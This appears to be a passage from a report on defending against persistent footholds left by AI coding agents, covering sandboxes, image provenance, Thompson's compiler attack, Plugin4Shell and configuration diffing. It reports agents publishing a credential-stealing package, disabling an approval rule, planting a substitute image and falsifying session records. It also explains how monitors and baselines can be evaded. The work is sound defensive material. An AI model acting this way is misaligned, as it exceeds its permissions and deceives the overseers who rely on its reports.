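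### What current sandboxes reset

Vyskočil and colleagues at first assumed that putting the agent in a container would be enough. They soon found they also had to control its network connections, repository access and credentials, and they built a separate safeguard for each.

Terok creates a new container and a new quarantined repository for every task, so a foothold in one container does not carry over to the next. A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless the user has allowed the destination, and it keeps a detailed log. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that checking the agent's commits before forwarding them is not trivial, especially if the agent is trying to hide something.

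They also list comparable sandboxes by isolation method, which largely determines what a fresh start can reset. For products other than Terok, the last two columns are inferences from the method.

| Sandbox | Isolation | What a fresh start resets | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terok | Container or micro-VM | The task's installed software, running programs and local files | Forwarded commits, and credentials in the vault |
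| Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox | Micro-VM | The virtual machine's disk, if operators delete it | Shared folders, or the whole disk if operators resume it |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Container or micro-VM | The container's temporary layer or the virtual disk, if operators delete it | Shared folders and anything operators save |
| nono | Operating-system rules on what the agent's programs may access | Nothing | Every change that the rules allow |

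Nono's approach can still prevent footholds, because its rules can forbid writing to a shell profile or a key list, but it has no clean copy to return to. Where a provider stores the session log outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does, a fresh sandbox can also receive the earlier conversation.

### Checking where an image came from

If operators replace the running system every day, an agent gains little by changing that system. It gains more by changing the recipe used to build the system's image, because every new machine will include the change. Suppose an agent adds a package to the recipe for its team's development image and a colleague approves the change without looking closely. The build service then builds and signs the image. Everyone on the team receives the package at the next update, and replacing a machine reinstalls the agent's foothold.

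Teams use several checks on an image and its source, each of which proves something different.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The image is identical to the one somebody chose | Whether that image was safe |
| Signature | Someone with the private key approved this hash | Whether an intruder had the key, and what the signer had checked |
| Build provenance | Which source and build process produced the image, if the record is genuine | Whether the source was harmless |
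| Reproducible build | Separate builds from the same source gave identical results | Whether the source, or a tool that all the builders used, was harmless |

Requesting an image by its hash is safer than requesting it by name, because someone can assign the name to a different image. In July, OpenAI's agents put a substitute image in a cache under a trusted name. A machine that requested the original by its hash and checked the result would have rejected the substitute.

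Provenance is a record of who built a piece of software, by what process and from what inputs. The most widely used scheme for it is SLSA, a public specification. Its Build track starts at level 0, which requires nothing. Level 1 requires a record, but the record is trivial to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, which reveals tampering that happens after the build. At level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps.

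Level 3 addresses a weakness that attackers exploited at TanStack, where a less trusted build left altered files in a cache that the release workflow later loaded. Part of level 2's protection, according to SLSA, is that it deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, so operators worried about a misaligned agent have more reason to want level 3.

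Even at SLSA level 3, an accurate record will show that the image came from the official recipe, with the agent's change in it. Version 1.2 of SLSA therefore restores requirements for managing source code that an earlier version had dropped. Branch protection and required reviewers can also cover the recipe.

The packages that a recipe installs are part of the image's source too, and an AI agent has already published a malicious one. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that referred to a nonexistent Python package. It created the package with code to steal credentials and published it on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

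The model had noted that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it continued because it believed it was in a simulation. The case is therefore weak evidence of a wish to persist, though good evidence of ability. A signature on the package would have proved only that the account's owner had published it. Trent recommends restricting installations to an internal server or a list of approved packages, which could have kept an unreviewed package out of an image.

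### Thompson's compiler

Checking the source code assumes that the finished program matches it. Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* showed how that assumption can fail, using the Unix C compiler as its example. A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to produce the next version.

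Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have spotted this, so he made a second alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He could then remove them from the source, and a person could read the clean source, compile it and still get an altered compiler.

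This form of persistence is unusually durable because an ordinary compilation triggers it and it survives the replacement of all the source code. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He credited the idea to an earlier Air Force study of the Multics operating system. Later writers identify that study as Karger and Schell's.

Accounts differ on whether anyone caught the altered compiler when Thompson tried it on colleagues at Bell Labs. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010, first published 2005) reports that nobody ever did. Online notes titled *Trusting Trust* report that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself and, in fixing that, unknowingly removed the alteration.

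### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler developed a way to use a second compiler to test whether a suspect compiler matches its source. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in 1998. In the notation used here, A is the suspect compiler, s is its published source, T is the second compiler, and c(s, T) is the result of compiling s with T.

1. Compile s with A and check that the result is A again. This shows that the process is repeatable, but an altered compiler would pass.
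2. Compile s with T to get c(s, T). This program will normally differ from A in its bytes, because T translates code differently. If s really is A's source, however, the two programs should behave the same way.
3. Compile s again, this time with c(s, T). The result, c(s, c(s, T)), should be identical to A, because a program that behaves like A has compiled the same source.

If the final result equals A bit for bit, A contains nothing that is missing from s. The suspect compiler never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot interfere. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to alter T, or the machine running the test, so that it produced the same hidden code.

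The test requires a compiler to produce identical output from identical input. A compiler can therefore fail without being malicious, because it writes the current time into its output or has some ordinary defect. Wheeler's first demonstration, on the small compiler tcc, ran into trouble with how tcc handled certain numbers. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and applied the method to three more compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

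Wheeler's method only partly addresses Thompson's argument. It shows that the program matches its source, so a reviewer can rely on reading the source, but it would not detect malicious code in the source itself. The reviewer still has to trust the second compiler and the comparison, but an attacker would need to compromise two independent systems in matching ways.

The same reasoning supports reproducible builds of whole images. Few teams would want to run such checks themselves, so Wheeler proposed that trusted organisations run them and publish the hashes of the results. If a coding agent helped make an image, it should not control the second build or the comparison, because the two builds would not be independent. None of the agent incidents described earlier involved an altered compiler, and most teams would get more protection from reviewing changes to the recipe.

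### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

A hash is useful only if somebody compares it with the content that arrives. In September 2026, Nevo, Granat and Hoffman of the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four leading coding agents did not make this comparison for plug-ins. Plug-ins are add-ons that developers install into an agent from an online marketplace.

Marketplaces can pin a plug-in to a Git commit that someone has reviewed. The commit's hash identifies that exact version, so later changes to the plug-in's repository should have no effect. The agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the repository could serve different code, and the agent would still report installing the pinned version.

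The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plug-in without the user doing anything. The attacker would first need control of the plug-in's repository, for example through a stolen account. This was realistic, since AIR had earlier reported that attackers could take over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use.

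*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a simple fix: the agent has to compare the delivered code with the pin and stop if they differ. AIR points out that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's machine handles the pin. AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says was not affected, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison with other marketplaces.

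The company told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages and gave this status in early October.

| Agent | Status | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, from June | Release notes did not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes included the new check |
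| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No entry describing such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google had moved most users to another product |

Digital Matters also found no entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so an organisation that relies on that catalogue to find outdated software could have missed it.

Red Hat (2026) warns that some Claude Code plug-ins update without a pinned content hash to check against, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. These plug-ins run with all the user's permissions.

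Plugin4Shell was a flaw that outsiders could exploit, and AIR does not describe an agent using it. But it also weakens an immutable environment, because plug-in updates installed after the container starts were not part of the checked image. Operators can avoid this by including the plug-ins in the image and turning off automatic updates.

A central setting can help enforce such a choice. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November GitHub began letting administrators require Copilot's skills, hooks and tool servers to come through plug-ins. Reviewers then have fewer places to inspect, but an error in how the agent installs plug-ins affects more of what it loads.

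### The cost to developers

Immutable images make small changes slower. On an ordinary laptop, a developer who needs a new tool just installs it. With an image, the developer has to edit the recipe and wait for a build, or install the tool again in every new container.

Empty caches also slow agents down. Suppose an agent starts 30 tasks a day, each in a fresh container, and spends four minutes per task downloading and compiling the same packages. That is two hours of waiting a day, although several agents can wait at once. A cache that is read-only for agents would save most of this time, but the operators would have to fill it from a trusted build.

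Vyskočil and colleagues treat convenience as part of security, since developers will not replace an insecure tool with one they dislike. Terok therefore runs vendors' coding agents unmodified, and its firewall allows commonly needed sites by default. They did not measure how much time Terok adds or saves.

Vyskočil and colleagues make a good case that the alternatives to disposable containers are worse. If developers have to approve every command, they eventually choose "allow all". Lists of forbidden commands also fail, because agents find other ways to do the same thing. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that could not use the Git command and reached Git through a Python script. Inside a disposable container, the agent can run any command, and people review the result in larger steps. However, Terok still asks the user about unfamiliar network destinations, and a developer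 who gets too many requests may start allowing them all.

Disposable containers and a credential vault take some work to set up but need little attention afterwards. Reviewing what leaves the container takes a person's time on every task, and a team under pressure is most likely to cut back on this review. If it does, the agent's changes to the repository and the image recipe will pass into the next environment unread.

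## Comparing configurations with a known baseline

Configuration diffing compares an environment's current files and settings with an earlier record, called the baseline. A program can use this comparison to list what an agent changed in the writable parts of its environment, so nobody has to read every file or guess in advance what the agent might leave behind. But some footholds change nothing on the systems that a team compares, and ordinary work produces far more differences than misbehaviour does.

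### From a trusted record to a decision

The team first records a state it trusts, ideally before any agent has used the machine. For most files, a list of content hashes is enough. Hashes take up little space but don't show how a file has changed, so the team also needs a copy of the text for shell profiles and instruction files. Some settings, such as a shared service's user list or branch protection rules, are not in ordinary files, and the team has to export them from the system that holds them.

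Later, a program makes the record again and lists everything new, missing or different. Suppose it finds nine differences after an agent has spent an afternoon setting up a test server. Seven are files from one installation, which is listed in the package manager's log. The eighth is a background service the user asked for. The ninth is a new line in the shell profile, which nobody can explain at first.

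The team adds the eight explained changes to the baseline so that the next comparison doesn't list them. It keeps a copy of the altered profile as evidence, finds out where the line came from, and removes the line if nobody needs it. If the line is a foothold, the team also has to look for others. A computer can compare thousands of files quickly, but a person usually has to find out why a file changed.

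File-integrity monitoring applies this method to chosen files on a machine, and drift detection applies it to cloud infrastructure. Many teams describe their servers, networks and access rules in text files, which a tool such as Terraform uses to build them. Drift is a difference between that description and what is running. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) lists bugs, manual changes and system updates among the causes of drift. Version-control review compares a proposed change to a project with the version the team last accepted.

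A team usually needs more than one of these methods. If an agent changes an access rule directly through the cloud provider, drift detection will show the change because the rule no longer matches its written description. If the agent edits the description and Terraform applies the edit, there is no drift, so a reviewer has to catch the change in the repository. Neither method covers Git's own hooks, which are in a folder that Git does not track, so the team needs a file monitor for those.

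Drift is also weak evidence of hostile intent. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), which draws on interviews with a major cloud provider, found that engineers often make valid changes outside the written description. They may be fixing an urgent fault or quickly trying several settings, and drift remains if they never copy the result back into the description.

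### What a comparison shows and misses

The table covers the main footholds described so far. Its entries are inferences from where each one normally resides.

| Foothold | Does a comparison show it? | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job, service or local account | Yes | A baseline that includes the lists of jobs, services and users |
| Changed shell profile or SSH key list | Yes | A way to tell the new line from ordinary edits |
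| Hook, instruction file or CI workflow file | Yes | Coverage of every branch, the home directory and Git's hidden folder |
| Altered item in a package cache | Often not | Hashes from the original source, because caches change constantly |
| Copied token that is still valid | No | The issuing service's records of tokens and their use |
| Account on an outside service | No | That service's own user list |
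| Change in an unmonitored location | No | A wider comparison, or a rebuild |
| Change made before the baseline | No | An older baseline or a clean image |

Copying a token doesn't change the original file. The copy may be on a computer the team doesn't control, and any later login with the copy looks valid.

A team can also record its baseline too late. If an agent adds a login key in February and the team records its baseline in March, the baseline will include the key, and later comparisons won't flag it. An immutable image largely avoids this problem for system files, because the image can serve as the baseline if its build recipe was clean.

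*T1546 Event Triggered Execution*, from the MITRE-affiliated Center for Threat-Informed Defense, rates how well security tools cover the ATT&CK technique that includes altered shell profiles. It gives the file-integrity monitoring in Microsoft's Azure cloud service a detection score of "Partial" because the tool misses some variants of the technique and can be noisy for others. The rating uses version 8.2 of ATT&CK, from early 2021, so the product has probably changed since.

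A newer entry, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1053.005 Scheduled Task*, uses version 16.1 and is somewhat more favourable. According to this entry, Microsoft's monitor may detect changes to the files and settings behind scheduled jobs, and may produce fewer false alarms because those locations are so specific. The monitor scans at least once an hour. Both entries are expert judgements, and neither gives a measured detection rate.

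Measurements are scarce, and the clearest recent one concerns drift in cloud configurations. In *Demo*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) introduced 62 changes into a test environment, eight of which affected security. A plain comparison with the baseline listed all 62. Ranking the changes by severity and showing only the upper levels cut the list to 17, including seven of the eight security changes. Ignoring expected changes as well cut it to 12 and kept the same seven. The eighth, a change to the software that runs a small cloud program, was left out because the rules ranked it as medium.

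Eight security changes are too few to give a reliable rate. The tool also failed at first to scan 80% of the workspaces (the separately managed parts of the environment) because it could not find some of their files. After a correction, it still failed to scan 15%. A team that looked only at the alerts might have assumed that the unscanned workspaces were clean.

### Why most alarms are false

Hostile changes are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed how to calculate the effect. Let p be the share of changes that are hostile, d the share of hostile changes that raise an alarm, and f the share of harmless changes that do. The share of alarms that are true is then

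p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an organisation's machines and repositories undergo 20,000 configuration changes a day and that one in a million is hostile, or one every 50 days on average. A monitor detects 95% of hostile changes and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 200 false alarms a day and 0.019 true ones, so only about one alarm in 10,500 would be true.

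Better detection would hardly change this. Even if a monitor caught every hostile change, only about one in 10,000 alarms would be true. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the share of true alarms to about one in 106. Axelsson's example had a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about a third of the alarms were false.

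The organisation could watch only the places where footholds are most likely, such as job lists, shell profiles, hooks and workflow files. Suppose these receive 200 of the 20,000 daily changes but 80% of the hostile ones. The organisation could also require a declared reason for each change and suppress the alarm when the change matches the reason. Suppose this removes 90% of the remaining false alarms. It would also suppress the alarm for some hostile changes, say 10% if the reason comes from an independent record, such as the user's request, and 50% if the agent writes the reason itself.

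| Method (illustrative) | False alarms per day | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Hostile changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch everything | 200 | One every 53 days | 1 in 10,500 | 95% |
| Watch selected files | 2 | One every 66 days | 1 in 133 | 76% |
| Selected files, independent reasons | 0.2 | One every 73 days | 1 in 16 | 68% |
| Selected files, reasons written by the agent | 0.2 | One every 132 days | 1 in 27 | 38% |

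Each restriction makes the alarms more believable but causes the monitor to miss more hostile changes. When the agent supplies the reasons for changes, the monitor misses most of the hostile ones. The team wouldn't notice this in its daily work, because it sees the same number of false alarms as when the reasons are independent.

Real alert records can be just as lopsided. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, covers 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. In 49% of cases, the alert had correctly identified an event that had a legitimate explanation. Configuration alerts would probably include many cases of this kind, because the file really has changed and only the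 reason is in doubt.

Teams that narrow their alerts seldom widen them again. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. If a team excludes the files that its coding agent edits every day, it should set a date to review that exclusion.

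### Keeping the comparison out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to both a file and its baseline can change the file and then update the baseline to match, so the comparison shows no difference. An overeager agent that isn't misaligned may also update the baseline if its task is to get a failing check to pass. Changing the baseline should therefore require an account that the agent cannot use.

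The comparison program and the channel that delivers its alerts need the same protection. If the agent can stop the program, remove files from the list it checks or redirect its alerts, a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that the machine is unchanged. At Bashi AI, agents briefly switched off the approval rule. Comparing the settings from before and after would have shown no difference, so the team would have needed a log of the changes in between.

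The host computer can read the container's disk from outside and store the record where the agent's account cannot write. The code server can export its branch rules in the same way. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) similarly recommends copying logs to a central store immediately, because capable intruders have cleared them from machines they controlled. It also recommends raising an alert if a source unexpectedly stops sending logs.

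Storing the records elsewhere does not help if the same credentials give access to both places. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI has since concluded that prevention, detection and mitigation should each have several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. It is also adding tripwires and automated tests that check whether the controls still work. A small team could run a similar test by regularly making a harmless change to a watched file and confirming that the alert arrives.

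### When another AI reviews the differences

An AI reviewer could read every alarm, which few teams have the staff to do. In the example, suppose it dismissed 99% of the false alarms from watching everything and passed on 90% of the true ones. About 1 in 118 of the remaining alarms would then be true, and the whole system would catch about 86% of hostile changes. Watching selected files gives a slightly lower share of true alarms, 1 in 133, and catches fewer hostile changes.

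There is little evidence that AI reviewers are this accurate at finding footholds. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested agents on a related problem, detecting and diagnosing faults in a cloud system. An ordinary agent succeeded in 50% of the detection tasks, and in 40% when one of its tools silently returned wrong output. The researchers built a system of two agents that had to check each property with two different tools. This raised average success across all tasks from 28% to 43.8% when the tools worked properly.

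These scores come from gpt-oss:120b, an open model much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and nobody was trying to hide the faults. Current models would probably do better. But false tool output matters especially when a reviewer inspects a machine through tools an agent could have altered. Checking the same setting in two independent ways would help a human reviewer too.

Wijk and colleagues used AI review at scale to investigate the July incident, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Their automated classifier was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories in one of their analyses. Someone investigating persistence would need to know which of the two an agent had attempted.

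A reviewer also has to read text that the agent under review may have written. An altered instruction file could contain a passage that persuades the reviewer to approve it, whether or not the agent intended this. The reviewer should therefore treat the files as evidence, not as instructions, and should have permission to raise an alarm but not to change the baseline. Using a different model from the agent's may help, since two copies of the same model could make the same mistake.

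Many security teams have adopted AI without settling such questions. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". A team can measure its AI reviewer's accuracy by mixing known test changes with the real ones and counting how many of the test changes the reviewer dismisses.

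### Slow detection and unanswered alerts

In Mandiant's investigations during 2025, intruders stayed in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone discovered them, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The IT workers are the closer comparison to a coding agent because their employers gave them access. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases and heard from an outsider or the intruder in the rest.

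These figures include only intrusions that were discovered and that Mandiant investigated, so they exclude any that remain hidden. Detection can be much faster. Yang and colleagues found that the supercomputing centre detected 66% of 227 successful attacks on the same day, although the investigations afterwards took 53 days on average. A nightly comparison could reveal a new scheduled job within a day if someone checked the result.

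*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. A company that sells AI tools sponsored the paper. SANS, the training organisation that published it, calculates that if each alert takes ten minutes, a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need almost 94 analysts. At that rate, the 200 daily false alarms in the example would take 33 hours, a full day's work for more than four people.

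Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by another vendor, gives a lower average, with about 28% of alerts left uninvestigated. In it, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Both vendors benefit from making the problem look large, but Yang and colleagues' alert counts make it plausible that the problem is large.

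Investigating an alert is not enough if work continues in the meantime, as it did after OpenAI's alert of 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if automated monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions raises an urgent alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The rule is sensible, but it depends on a low false-alarm rate. At 0.2 false alarms a day, a team would have to decide whether to pause about once every five days, but at 200 a day it would have to investigate constantly or stop following the rule.

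### What process logs and session records add

A configuration comparison shows the lasting result of a change, whoever made it. It doesn't show which program made the change or why, and it can miss something that appeared and disappeared between two scans. Process logs, which record the programs that run on a machine, can provide some of this missing information. MITRE combines configuration comparisons with process logs in its advice on shell profiles and scheduled jobs. It takes a similar approach to cloud services, where the creation of an automatic function may precede odd behaviour from a new account.

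Process logs are also noisy. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested systems that detect intrusions from records of how programs and files interact. One of them, Nodlink, had a false-positive rate of 18.5%, or 39,830 false alarms. Grouping processes with similar activity produced about a third as many groups as false alarms, but an analyst would still have had thousands to consider. Logs from one source can also miss an attack entirely. Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks from the period covered by their alert data and found that four could not be detected from the network alerts.

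An agent's session record can show why the agent made a change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. These records should help distinguish a faulty tool or a planted instruction from an error in the agent's reasoning. However, some agents in the July incident falsified parts of their session records, so an investigator should check the record against logs that the agent could not write to.

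The process log might show that an installer wrote the unexplained line in the shell profile, and the session record might show that the agent ran that installer to get a tool for the test server. The line would then probably be harmless. If the agent had written the line directly and nothing in the request called for it, the team would have reason to stop the agent and search for other footholds.

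A team can trace a foothold to its origin only if it still has records from that time. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives intruders continued access, lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly delete logs after 90 days. Similarly, a team that keeps only last month's baseline cannot work out when an older foothold appeared or which agent session to examine.
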